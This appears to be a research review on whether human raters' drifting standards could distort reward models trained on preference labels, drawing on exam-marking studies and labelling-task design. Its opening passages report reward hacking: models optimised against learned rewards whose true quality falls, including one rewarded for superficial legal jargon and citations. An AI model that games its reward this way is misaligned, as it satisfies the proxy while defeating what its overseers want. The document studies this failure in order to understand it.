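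*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the result. As the AI moved further from its starting point, gold scores first rose in proportion to the square root of the distance, then fell, while scores from the trained reward models kept rising. The distance is the KL divergence, which is the average of the log ratio in the penalty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines with DPO and related methods, which don't train a separate reward model.

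Aouad and colleagues asked how far more labels would help. In their theoretical model, the improvement in true quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is how much the quality of replies varies, K is how far the AI may move from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given reply is relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the ceiling. If p is 1 and M is 300,000, the logarithm is about 13.3. Doubling M raises the logarithm to 14.0 and the ceiling by less than 3%. Once K exceeds the logarithm, letting the AI move further without collecting more data brings no benefit and risks making its answers worse.

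Tests of the pattern used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula fitted well, including when random errors were added to the labels.

In these experiments, the gold model supplies the labels and also defines what counts as good, so more labels bring the reward model closer to the right target. If a change in the raters' state shifted their choices, more labels would instead teach the reward model to match those shifted choices more closely. A tighter penalty would limit how much the AI learns from the shifted choices, but would also limit what it learns from the raters' sound judgments.

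The two problems can also occur together if training finds replies that exploit a learned bonus for warmth more thoroughly than any reply the raters saw. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which the model was rewarded for superficial features of legal writing, such as citations and jargon. During training, that reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The report doesn't describe a reward learned from raters, so it is evidence about optimisation, not labelling.

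### Would the shift be diluted?

There are good reasons to think that small shifts usually disappear. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk address the most obvious one, that a few distressed raters can't matter in a very large dataset. A larger dataset helps only if a smaller share of its labels comes from affected raters. Doubling the number of labels leaves the warm reply's share at 53% if a fifth of them still come from raters in the altered state, but lowers it to 51.5% if all the new labels come from unaffected raters. A developer who uses several vendors with different working conditions may already get some of this protection.

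Other training signals can weaken the shift further. OpenAI says its rewards also reflect whether answers are correct, safe and consistent with its written rules. If the reward learned from raters has a quarter of the total weight and the other signals are neutral about warmth, the gap of 0.12 becomes 0.03. At λ = 0.1, the AI would give the warm reply 57% of the time instead of 77%. If one of the other signals penalises excessive comfort, the shift could vanish or reverse.

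Some reward models tolerate many labeling errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained on labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Replacing a quarter of the labels at random did no measurable harm. Moving labels by one level made little difference, even when every label was moved, because the method learns where raters set the boundaries between levels. That should help if tired raters only choose stronger or weaker labels. It wouldn't necessarily help if they gave more weight to warmth, since the reward model would learn that as a real preference.

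Together, these points make it unlikely that a modest change in some raters' state would noticeably alter an AI's overall behaviour, but they are less reassuring about narrow groups of prompts. Raters' distress might affect only conversations about grief or self-harm, where no program can check the answer and other signals may reveal little about tone. Suppose such conversations are 2% of the total, and the share of warm replies in them rises from 50% to 77%. The share across all conversations would rise by only about half a percentage point, so a developer tracking the overall figure would probably not notice.

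## Can training and monitoring keep raters' standards steady?

Examination boards have worked with human raters for far longer than AI developers have. Hundreds of people can spend weeks marking a national exam, and a pupil's result shouldn't depend on who marked the essay or when. Boards therefore estimate how severe each rater is, check whether that changes over time, and retrain or drop raters whose marks stray from the standard. This is easier than it is with AI outputs because senior examiners can usually agree on a reference score for an essay.

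### The many-facet Rasch model

If one rater's scores average 1.5 and another's average 2.7, the first rater may be more severe or may have received weaker essays. The many-facet Rasch model, which Michael Linacre published in 1989, separates the two explanations. Huang (2023), in *Modeling Rating Order Effects Under Item Response Theory Models for Rater-Mediated Assessments*, gives it in essentially this form:

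log(probability of score j / probability of score j − 1) = ability − task difficulty − rater severity − step j

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the next higher score. The step term allows some points on the scale to be harder to reach than others.

In this invented example, two equally good essays are scored from 0 to 3. Both writers have an ability of 1, the task has a difficulty of 0, and the three steps are −1, 0 and 1. A severe rater (severity 1) scores one essay, and a lenient rater (severity −1) scores the other. For the severe rater, the log-odds of a 1 over a 0 are 1 − 0 − 1 − (−1) = 1, so a 1 is 2.7 times as likely as a 0. The log-odds for the next two steps are 0 and −1. For the lenient rater, the three log-odds are 3, 2 and 1.

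| Rater | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Scores 2 | Scores 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 13% | 37% | 37% | 13% | 1.5 |
| Lenient | 0.2% | 4% | 26% | 70% | 2.7 |

To correct for differences in raters' severity, the model first has to estimate them, which requires raters to score some of the same essays. If one of two raters consistently gives lower marks to the essays they share, that rater is the more severe. Without any overlap, low marks could come from a severe rater or from weak essays, and there is no way to tell which.

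The Rasch model also assumes that a rater is about equally severe on every essay. *Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) applied it and two other statistical methods to three years of English school exams in geography and psychology. The estimated differences in severity between markers were large under the Rasch model and modest under the other two methods. But the Rasch model fitted the data poorly, probably because some markers were harsher on particular candidates or questions than on others. A rater who marks down only blunt answers would cause the same problem, because no single severity figure describes that rater.

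Correcting for a rater's average severity can make an individual score worse. Raczynski (2014) notes in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training* that a generally severe rater may have scored a particular essay correctly, in which case the adjustment would introduce an error.

### Letting severity change

To test for drift, a researcher estimates each rater's severity separately for each day. Suppose the severe rater's estimate is 0.4 on Monday and 1.0 on Friday, each with a standard error of 0.15. The change is 0.6, with a standard error of √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.21, so it is nearly three standard errors from zero and unlikely to be due to chance. This rater would give an essay like the one above an average score of 2.0 on Monday and 1.5 on Friday.

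This works well when one rater drifts away from colleagues but badly when everyone drifts together, because the model measures severity relative to other raters. If all of them are 0.6 more severe by Friday and no essay was scored both before and after the change, the results will look the same as if Friday's essays were weaker. Detecting a shared shift requires a fixed reference, such as check essays with agreed scores.

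Huang's models have the same limitation. They allow for a rater whose standard stays constant up to some point in the queue and then changes. In the first version, severity changes at a constant rate after that point. For example, a rater scoring 100 pieces of work might start with a severity of 1 and, after the seventieth piece, become 0.02 more severe with each one, reaching 1.6 by the end. In the second version, severity varies randomly around its original level after that point.

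In simulations with five raters and 500 or 1,000 people to score, the new models recovered the built-in changes well, while the ordinary model estimated both the raters and the people they scored less accurately. This is expected, because Huang generated the data from the new models. But the first version fixes the average shift across raters at zero, so if all five became harsher, it would have to attribute the shared change to something else, such as weaker work late in the queue.

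Huang also applied the models to a real creativity test with three raters, and the second version fitted well. One rater's standard became erratic after only 31 pieces of work. Huang suggests that tiredness and the many ways of seeing creativity both contributed, but warns that the sample was small. If the result is right, this rater's problem was random error.

### How far examiners drift

Baird and colleagues review several studies of drift over days or weeks, with conflicting results. Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed ten raters who spent one week scoring writing by 8,285 primary-school pupils. Nine became more severe and one more lenient. If each rater had been equally likely to move either way, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, which suggests a shared shift. Pinot de Moira and colleagues (2002) also found a small average increase in severity among 78 raters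 over several weeks.

Larger or later studies show less of a common trend. Myford and Wolfe (2009) found that only a small proportion of 101 raters drifted, in both directions, and the unstable raters tended to be off on a single check rather than move steadily. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) found no common direction in England's national curriculum tests, but large variation within individual raters.

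These summaries give the direction of drift more often than its size. A report for England's National Assessment Agency, *Changes in the severity of marking as a function of number of scripts marked* (2009), gives both for a school writing test. On the shorter of two tasks, experienced markers were on average 0.4 marks too severe at the start, and new markers 0.9. By the fifth check, the experienced markers had become about a quarter of a mark more lenient and the new markers about half a mark, roughly equal to the original gap between the two groups.

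But this drift brought both groups closer to the correct marks. Like Mathur and colleagues' crowd workers, the markers may have been getting used to the task. They also knew that someone was checking them and that they could lose the job if they did poorly, so they may have been more careful on the checks than on ordinary essays.

The largest study avoided that problem by hiding its checks. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), from a US scoring company, analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to short written answers with known correct scores. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average error was about 0.15 points, and it did not change over the days that raters worked. Lasting differences between raters accounted for 3% of the variation in error size, differences between answers accounted for 22%, and most of the rest was unexplained.

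This is reassuring about accuracy but is weaker evidence about severity, because the study measured the size of each error and ignored its direction. A rater who scored a tenth of answers one point too high in the first week, and a tenth one point too low in the second, would appear unchanged. The raters had also passed a test before they started, and supervisors monitored them, so the study can't show how steady people are without that supervision.

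A rater's severity may also change from one year to the next. Baird and colleagues found that severity correlated moderately between years in geography but not significantly in psychology. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), which covers 2002 to 2014, reports that individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, which made predictions from one exam to the next difficult. A vendor therefore shouldn't use last year's measure of a rater's severity to correct this year's scores.

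Drift in raters' standards can still have little effect on final results. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* estimates that drift across administrations moved students' scaled scores by less than one point, on tests with ranges of 432 to 582 points. Those scores cover a whole test, so raters' errors on different questions can partly cancel out. A reward model learns from individual labels, so a shift confined to one kind of prompt could matter more.

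### Scoring old answers again

If raters give lower scores this year, they may have become more severe or the answers may have become worse. Boards can separate the two by mixing some of last year's answers into this year's work. Those old answers haven't changed, so a change in their scores should come from the raters.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show that the usual comparison of old and new averages can indicate drift where there is none, because of how boards pick the answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores are either 1 or 2, and that any two raters give an answer the same score 80% of the time, both last year and this year.

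| Old scores in the sample | Scores that fall | Scores that rise | Change in average | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ones, 50 twos | 10 | 10 | 0 | No drift |
| 10 ones, 90 twos | 18 | 2 | −0.16 | More severe |
| 80 ones, 20 twos | 4 | 16 | +0.12 | More lenient |

The raters do not differ between the rows. A score of two can only fall and a score of one can only rise, so more scores will fall in a sample with many twos.

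Their remedy uses the scores that boards often collect from a second rater in the original year, which show how much disagreement is normal. If the second rater gave a one to 20% of last year's twos, and raters now do the same, the standard hasn't moved. If raters now give a one to 35% of them, it probably has. The method makes this comparison separately for each original score and then combines the results. In a large simulation, it detected drift well and seldom raised false alarms, whereas the usual analysis was ineffective.

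An AI developer who rechecks only the outputs that raters once labelled "harmful" faces the same problem. Any label that changes can only change to "harmless", so raters will seem to have become more lenient even if they haven't.

### Time away and tests before work

Examiners can also start to forget a standard when they aren't using it. Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018), in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, found that essay raters for the GRE, a US test for admission to graduate school, scored less accurately the more days they had been away. So although shorter shifts helped the speaking-test raters in Ling and colleagues' experiment, long breaks between sessions can hurt accuracy.

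As a precaution, raters often take a short test on essays with known scores before each session, but they may not need one every day. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, had 46 experienced raters score up to 630 essays each. The benefit of a test on the first day lasted for at least three scoring days. Together, the two studies suggest that a refresher is more useful after a break than on every morning of continuous work.

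Boards also use tests to decide who may score. In *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring* (Ricker-Pedley, 2011), 45 raters took a 75-essay test and then scored another 100 essays. Those who did better on the test scored the later essays more accurately. A ten-essay version of the test sorted raters into the same groups as the full test 87% of the time.

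Short tests become less strict when people may retake them. In the US programme with 1,329 raters, candidates had to score at least seven answers out of ten correctly on one of two sets. A candidate who is right 60% of the time would pass a given set 38% of the time, and at least one of the two 62% of the time. A single 75-answer test with the same pass mark would let that person through only about 4% of the time. (The programme also failed anyone on a set if they missed a score by two points, which would lower the first two figures.)

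Among those who passed, better test results predicted only slightly better work. Candidates who had missed by two points on one set but passed the other went on to make errors that were 0.02 points larger on average. Experience, education and a current teaching job did not predict the quality of their work. Candidates are also probably rested and trying hard when they take a test, so it is a poor guide to how their judgment will change late in a shift.

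### Frame-of-reference training

The best-studied way to improve raters is frame-of-reference training. A trainer explains each quality that raters will judge and describes strong, middling and weak performance. Raters then score practice examples, and the trainer reveals the reference scores and explains them. The aim is for all raters to understand each score in the same way. Older programmes mostly warned raters about common errors, such as leniency or letting one good quality raise every score, and had inconsistent results.

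Most of the evidence comes from experiments on rating job performance. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared four kinds of training on four outcomes, including leniency and accuracy. Roch, Woehr and colleagues updated it in *Rater training revisited* (2012) with more than four times as many studies, and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy.

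Differential accuracy, roughly how well a rater's scores rank people on each quality, was one of the two kinds of accuracy that improved most. This is encouraging for preference labels, which record only the order of two outputs.

Some of the benefit of training may come from practice alone. *Rater training*, an experiment with a stricter control group than earlier studies, found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. Maniar ran a randomised trial with 47 surgeons who judged trainees' suturing, and reports in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments* that the training had no significant effect on the assessment tools. A trial of that size could easily miss a modest benefit.

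Results for exam markers are mixed too. *A review of literature on marking reliability research* (Tisi, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2004 experiment in which experienced English markers who had received marked examples were no more accurate than those who had not. Those markers may already have known how to apply the mark scheme. In a 2010 experiment with 24 psychology markers, half of them new, training improved accuracy, and the improvement carried over to very similar questions.

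Meetings seem to add little. The 2010 experiment found the benefit of a face-to-face meeting small and doubtful, and a study of history markers found no significant difference between those who attended a meeting and those who didn't. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 essay raters to train alone or in a group, then had them all score the same 50 essays. The two groups were equally accurate. This supports training raters alone, which is cheaper, but Raczynski had no untrained group, so the result doesn't show how much either method helped.

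### What improves, and for how long

"Better rating" can mean that raters are more consistent with themselves, agree more with each other, or come closer to a reference score. Davis, in *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*, measured all three in 20 experienced English teachers. They scored 100 recorded answers from the TOEFL speaking test in each of four sessions, one before training and three after it, over about three weeks.

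| Outcome | Before training | After training | With further experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Already typical of working examiners | No clear need for improvement | Little change |
| Agreement with other raters | Lower | Higher | Little change |
| Agreement with reference scores | Lower | Higher | Rose somewhat further |

The teachers had seen some scored examples, but not the scoring guide, before the first session. Davis suggests that the examples alone may have taught them much of the scale. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the later improvement could have come from practice.

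Few studies cover much more than three weeks. *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training* (2020) notes that most knowledge about rater training comes from experiments on short-term effects. The evidence supports training raters before they start and reminding them of the standard after a break, but it doesn't show that one good course keeps their judgment steady for a year.

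### Feedback during the work

Exam boards can also give raters feedback during marking. Tisi and colleagues report that some studies found more reliable marking after feedback, while others found no benefit. One study of a speaking test concluded that even experienced examiners needed repeated training and feedback to become consistent in their own marking.

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tracked essay raters over five periods while giving feedback to their table leaders, who explained it to the raters. The raters drifted towards the average severity. This makes scores fairer, because a pupil's score depends less on who marks the essay, but it makes scores more accurate only if the average severity was right.

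Feedback through a team leader can also spread the leader's own views. Baird and colleagues cite an analysis in which markers' severity depended on the group they had trained with, even though a central panel had set the correct marks. An earlier study of A-level marking attributed 8–16% of the variation in accuracy to teams. The figure was about 1% in the large US study, where all raters followed a standard course, with scripted videos for remote staff. Training raters in groups can therefore make their labels more correlated.

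The person checking a rater's work should not see the original score. Baird and colleagues report that supervisors' marks differed significantly less from the original score when they could see it. For the same reason, an AI vendor will probably overestimate its raters' accuracy if its reviewers approve or reject labels already on the screen.

Checks can also be slow to reveal a change in one rater. In the US programme, about 5% of the answers were hidden checks, so a rater who scored 200 answers in a day would complete about ten. If the rater's errors had a standard deviation of 0.4 points (an assumed figure), the margin of error on that day's average would be about 0.25 points, and a drift of 0.1 would be too small to detect. Pooling the checks from 20 such raters reduces the margin to about 0.06, so hidden checks can detect a shift shared by the whole group much sooner than a change in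 one tired rater.

### When raters should disagree

All of this assumes there is a right score to move towards. Even for essays, the right score is partly a convention. Tisi and colleagues accept that markers may legitimately disagree about an essay. In 1949 Stephen Wiseman proposed adding up the independent impressions of four markers without asking them to agree. He argued that as long as each marker was self-consistent, their differences gave a fuller picture of the pupil.

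Training can also increase agreement without improving the marking. In a 2007 study of English marking that Tisi and colleagues describe, training seemed to make some experienced markers more cautious, so that they avoided very high and very low marks. Markers who all stay near the middle will agree more often, but their scores are less useful for telling excellent essays from poor ones.

With AI preferences, the loss could be larger. Suppose 60% of users prefer a direct reply and 40% a gentle one, and raters are split the same way. Two randomly chosen raters would agree 52% of the time, and a reward model would learn a reward gap of log(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. If the developer then trains the raters to treat directness as correct, and 95% of them choose the direct reply, agreement rises to about 91% and the gap to 2.9, though users' preferences haven't changed. The developer may have good reasons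 to prefer direct replies, but higher agreement among raters is not evidence that this decision about how the AI should behave was right.

The exam methods transfer best to labels with an agreed standard. Experts can usually set a reference answer for whether a reply invents a court case or breaks a written rule about weapons. Training, a qualification test, and hidden checks (known in AI work as anchor items) should help with such labels.

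Training and monitoring help less when raters choose between two honest replies that differ in tone. Comparisons already cancel out a rater's general severity, the error that the Rasch model is designed to correct. In Davis's study, training improved raters' agreement with other people and with reference scores, but their self-consistency was satisfactory from the start. If the same is true of AI raters, training will do least for self-consistency, the one outcome that still has a clear meaning when people's tastes legitimately differ.

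Developers can still train how raters work without telling them which reply should win. Davis found that the more proficient raters went back to the example answers more often and took longer to decide. These habits may just be signs of a careful person, so making everyone slow down might not make them more accurate. But developers could require raters to read both replies to the end and look up any factual claim that affects their choice. That would address skipped checks, the most plausible danger late in a shift, and leave raters free to disagree about warmth.

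## Which changes to the rating task make labels more reliable?

Developers can also change the rating task instead of the raters. They can vary how many outputs raters see at once, the order they see them in, the buttons they use, and how long they work without a break. Most of these changes cost less than a training course, but most of the evidence for them comes from other kinds of work.

| Change | Fault it targets | What people judged in the main tests |
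|---|---|---|
| Comparisons instead of scores | Differences in severity, moving criteria | Aesthetic quality, image captions |
| A separate random order for each rater | Sequence effects, drift within a session | Mammograms |
| Breaks and shorter sessions | Lapses and tiredness | Wikipedia articles, pictures, spoken exam answers |
| One question per screen | Questions answered carelessly | Tweets |
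| "Tie" and "no view" buttons | Forced guesses | Aesthetic quality, AI reasoning |
| A bias checklist for the task's designer | Anchoring and similar biases | Search results |
| Training raters to fit the preference formula | Raters judging by a different rule from the one the algorithm assumes | Routes in a simple game |

Only the last of these tests used preference labels to train a reward model, and that model was for a game. None of the tests randomly assigned raters of chatbot replies to either the original task or a changed one and compared how reliable their labels were.

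### Comparisons instead of scores

People who would rank outputs in the same order may still use a rating scale very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts scored aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. Individual experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their shares of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Asking raters to compare outputs instead avoids much of this problem, because a rater's general tendency to score high or low affects both outputs equally.

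The experts agreed modestly more with the group when they compared pairs than when they gave scores. Their individual rankings correlated with the group's ranking at 0.78 to 0.92 for pairs and 0.71 to 0.87 for scores.

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that eight people were faster and agreed more when they compared captions than when they scored them. To make the methods comparable, the researchers turned each person's scores into comparisons and left out pairs with equal scores. This probably raised agreement between the scores by removing many close calls, which makes the higher agreement for comparisons more convincing, though eight people is a small sample.

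In the test most similar to rating chatbot replies, from *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two AI models judged pieces of advice. They agreed on which of two answers was better 87.7% of the time when they compared each piece directly with a reference answer, and 74.6% of the time when they scored each piece separately. The direct comparisons also combined two readings, one with each answer first, which may explain part of the difference.

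Scoring ten replies takes ten judgments, while comparing every pair takes 45, so some of the extra reliability of comparisons may come from the extra judgments. A comparison also doesn't show whether both replies were bad. The AI company Cohere collects both scores and comparisons when it evaluates its models. According to *Command A* (2025), raters score each reply from 1 to 5, can tick common failures, and then say which reply they prefer and whether it is slightly or much better. The scores keep the information that a comparison loses, but collecting both takes longer.

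Adaptive pairing reduces the number of comparisons by using software to match outputs that have done about equally well so far, as in a chess tournament. Exam researchers who use it have reported very high reliability, but critics, notably Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment, argue that the method inflates the figure.

Adaptive pairing can hide signs that raters are guessing. Suppose four outputs are equally good and raters choose by tossing a coin. In the first round, A beats B and C beats D. If the second round pairs the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other, as adaptive pairing does, the results will always fit a consistent ranking. If it pairs A with D and B with C instead, there is a one in four chance that the results form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Such a circle would suggest guessing, but adaptive pairing makes it impossible.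 A developer can check for this problem by setting aside some randomly chosen pairs and testing whether the scores predict raters' choices on them.

### A separate random order for each rater

Shuffling a batch separately for each rater spreads any effect of position or of earlier items across the whole batch.

Suppose raters gradually become less willing to call outputs harmful, so that an output is four percentage points less likely to get that label at the end of a batch than at the start. If all raters see the outputs in the same order, this drift lowers the last output's rate of harmful labels by four points but doesn't affect the first output's. If each rater gets a separate random order, the drift lowers every output's rate by about two points on average. Comparisons between outputs are then fair, but the overall rate is still about two points too low.

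The largest test of changing the order in which raters see cases comes from breast cancer screening. In England, two expert readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Both traditionally worked through a batch in the same order, so they might have been tired for the same women. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) examined more than 170,000 cases from seven readers. The recall rate was 2.3% higher for the first ten cases after a break than for the next ten. Rested readers may have found more cancers or raised more false alarms.

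*Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* describes the trial that followed in 44 screening centres. In a random half of the batches, the two readers worked in opposite orders, so that each would be freshest for different women. The results, published in 2016, showed no significant difference in the number of cancers found, as would be expected if readers hardly get worse over a batch.

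The trial provides less evidence about contrast or the gambler's fallacy, which depend on the items just before the current one. Giving raters separate orders is still worth doing to counter those effects because the software costs almost nothing. The main restriction is that turns from one conversation need to stay together.

### Breaks and shorter sessions

Breaks keep some online workers going for longer, but the evidence that they improve each label is weak. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, assigned 30 Mechanical Turk workers to each combination of three tasks and three conditions. Some workers had no breaks, some got a comic to read, and some got a game in which they could bet part of their earnings at fair odds. The researchers' regression implies these averages:

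| Task | Items completed without breaks | With the game | With the comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 5 | 16 | 25 |
| Merging database entries | 13 | 17 (not significant) | 36 |
| Identifying pictures | 48 | 22 | 71 (not significant) |

The game made people leave the picture task sooner, perhaps because it interrupted quick, easy work. Accuracy improved slightly with breaks, but not significantly.

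Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015), in *And Now for Something Completely Different*, tried a similar approach with a dice game and a serial story. *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, a reader's notes on the study, reports that the diversions increased retention by 20% on the Wikipedia task and had no effect on accuracy.

Results from other jobs are similar. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 samples with a total of 2,335 people. Short breaks made people feel more energetic and less tired, by about 0.35 standard deviations each, but had no significant overall effect on performance. Breaks may be worth providing for the raters' sake, but they won't necessarily improve the labels.

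The case for shorter sessions is somewhat better, because Ling and colleagues found that speaking-test raters were more accurate in them. The right session length is less clear. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that only four of 608 publications on whether vigilance declines over time were real-world studies. One radar study found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes, while another, with 16 operators, found none.

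Sessions can also be too short. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) cites three studies in which labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. Raters who stop every 15 minutes may spend much of their time getting used to the task again. A paid five-minute break in every hour also raises the price of labels by about 9%, unless raters work faster afterwards.

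### One question per screen

A rater who answers several questions on one screen may tick one box and move on. The tweet experiment by Kern and colleagues suggests this happens, because people labeled fewer tweets as hate speech and fewer as offensive language when both options were on the same screen.

Splitting the questions created a new problem because their order affected the labels. When raters judged all their tweets for one label before starting on the other, they labeled 59.0% of tweets "offensive" if that question came first and 54.4% if it came second. The researchers suggest that tiredness may have lowered the quality of the second round.

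They also trained language models on the labels from each layout and tested them on labels from all five. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy of 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on offensive and non-offensive tweets. For hate speech, the single-screen model was in the middle of the range. No layout was best for both labels, and since nobody knows the correct labels, the experiment can't show which layout made people more accurate. Splitting the questions also increased the number of screens from 50 to 100.

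A developer could apply the idea to preference labels by asking raters which reply is more accurate before asking which is better. Raters would then find it harder to skip the facts. The added question might also make accuracy count for more in their final choice. That would be attribute reweighting by design, so the developer would have to decide whether it was desirable.

### "Tie" and "no view"

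Without a tie button, a rater who sees no difference between two replies has to guess. Such ties may be common. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people labelled 100 comparisons and could choose between two kinds of tie as well as a winner. Ties made up 41% to 53% of each person's labels. All three gave the same label to 70 of the comparisons, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.71. But nobody did the task without tie buttons, so the result doesn't show that the buttons helped.

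Tie buttons also let raters avoid difficult choices. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual experts declared ties on anywhere from 0% to 25.7% of pairs, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. The researchers suspect that too many ties hide real differences in quality, but the experts who declared the most ties may simply have had unusual taste.

Developers then have to decide how to count ties. If they discard ties, A's share rises from 82% to 86% when the hypothetical rater described earlier grows more cautious. Cohere counts a tie as half a win for each side, and under that rule the same change in caution would lower A's share from 75% to 71%. Both methods make a change in caution look like a change in preference, but counting half-wins keeps A's share closer to the 76% that this rater would give A if forced to choose.

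A "no view" button is for raters who can't judge the replies, perhaps because both are about tax law. The developer should leave those labels out but keep ties, since a tie means that the rater considers the replies equally good, which a reward model should learn. The button might remove some of the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, but they didn't test one. A vendor that pays by the item should also track how often each rater presses the button, since it is the quickest answer available.

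### A checklist for designers

*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) adapts 12 questions that Kahneman and two co-authors wrote for business decisions. One is whether workers might use an early item as a reference point, and another is whether they can see other people's answers. The task designer goes through the list before collecting any labels.

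The researchers tried it on a task in which people judged whether web search results supported or opposed a position, such as keeping zoos open. In a pilot, agreement was 0.21. Workers' first labels had a correlation of 0.31 with the average of their later ones, which the researchers took as a sign of anchoring. After they revised the task, agreement rose to 0.79 and the correlation fell to 0.04.

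The checklist can't explain all of that improvement. The researchers had also removed the ambiguous search results, and people agree more about clear cases whatever their biases. They had hired workers with better records too. The original correlation might not have been caused by anchoring, because a worker who generally gives high ratings will give them to both the first item and the later ones.

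Going through 12 questions takes little effort and may reveal a problem that is easy to fix. But a developer who copied the revision and dropped every ambiguous pair would lose the close calls that teach a reward model how to make trade-offs.

### Training raters to fit the formula

Raters may judge carefully and consistently but use a different rule from the one built into the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a delivery van loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these values, then compared short stretches of driving.

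Suppose one clip shows the van picking up a coin while driving away from the goal, and the other shows it driving straight towards the goal without finding a coin. A rater who adds up the points within each clip prefers the first, while one who judges the quality of the driving prefers the second. An algorithm based on the assumption that raters add up points will misinterpret the second rater's choice and may learn that coins matter more than the goal.

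The researchers tried three ways of bringing people's choices closer to a particular rule.

- Displaying each clip's score under the rule worked well, with about 40 people per group. But it requires knowing the true values in advance, in which case there is no need for raters.
- Training people to calculate the score also worked for both rules, with ten people per group. When people moved on to a different game, training in adding up points still had an effect, but training in judging decisions did not.
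- Rewording the question had a small effect, with nine people per group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards adding up points. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

Getting people to follow a rule didn't always produce a better reward function. Rewards learned from people trained to add up points led to good driving less often than rewards learned from the untrained group. The researchers attribute this to the technical difficulty of recovering rewards from such choices. In the new game, people trained in the harder rule reported more trouble focusing, and the researchers suspect that the training had tired them. Training meant to fix mismatched labels could therefore make raters more tired.

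The rules differ only when a task involves a series of decisions, so this kind of training helps little with choosing between two single replies. The researchers expect it to be more useful for AI systems that work through many steps.

### Anchor items and hidden repeats

Developers can use anchor items and hidden repeats to measure drift and decide when to act. Anchor items can reveal a shift that all the raters share, but only where experts can agree on an answer. Hidden repeats also work for matters of taste. If most of a rater's changed labels move in the same direction, the rater's standard has probably shifted.

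In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in papers about language technology and marked the ones that annoyed them. They worked in two batches, and each researcher read the items in their own random order. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared later without notice.

| | First annotator | Second annotator |
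|---|---|---|
| Repeats with the same label | 61 of 80 | 67 of 80 |
| Changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Changed from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |

(The other changes involved labels such as "unsure".) The changes were roughly balanced, and neither annotator showed significant drift. But the test was weak, because the first annotator's seven changes would have been statistically significant only if all seven had gone the same way, and the second annotator's two changes were too few to be significant.

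The repeats also couldn't be used to detect a shift between the batches, because each item was repeated within the same batch. The second annotator found 5.6% of the uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 28. Repeating some first-batch items in the second batch would have helped show whether the annotator's standard had changed.

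To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% threshold, a developer needs roughly

repeats = 7.85 × share of labels that change / (net shift)²

The net shift is the share of labels that change in one direction minus the share that change in the other. For a shift of five percentage points, the formula gives these results:

| Share of labels that change | Repeats needed |
|---|---|
| 9%, as for the first annotator's "annoying" label | 280 |
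| 20% | 630 |
| 32%, as in the three-day retest of AI preferences | 1,000 |

Repeating items is still efficient because each item is compared with itself. A developer who used different items at the start and end would need about 680 at each point to detect a rise from 10% to 15%.

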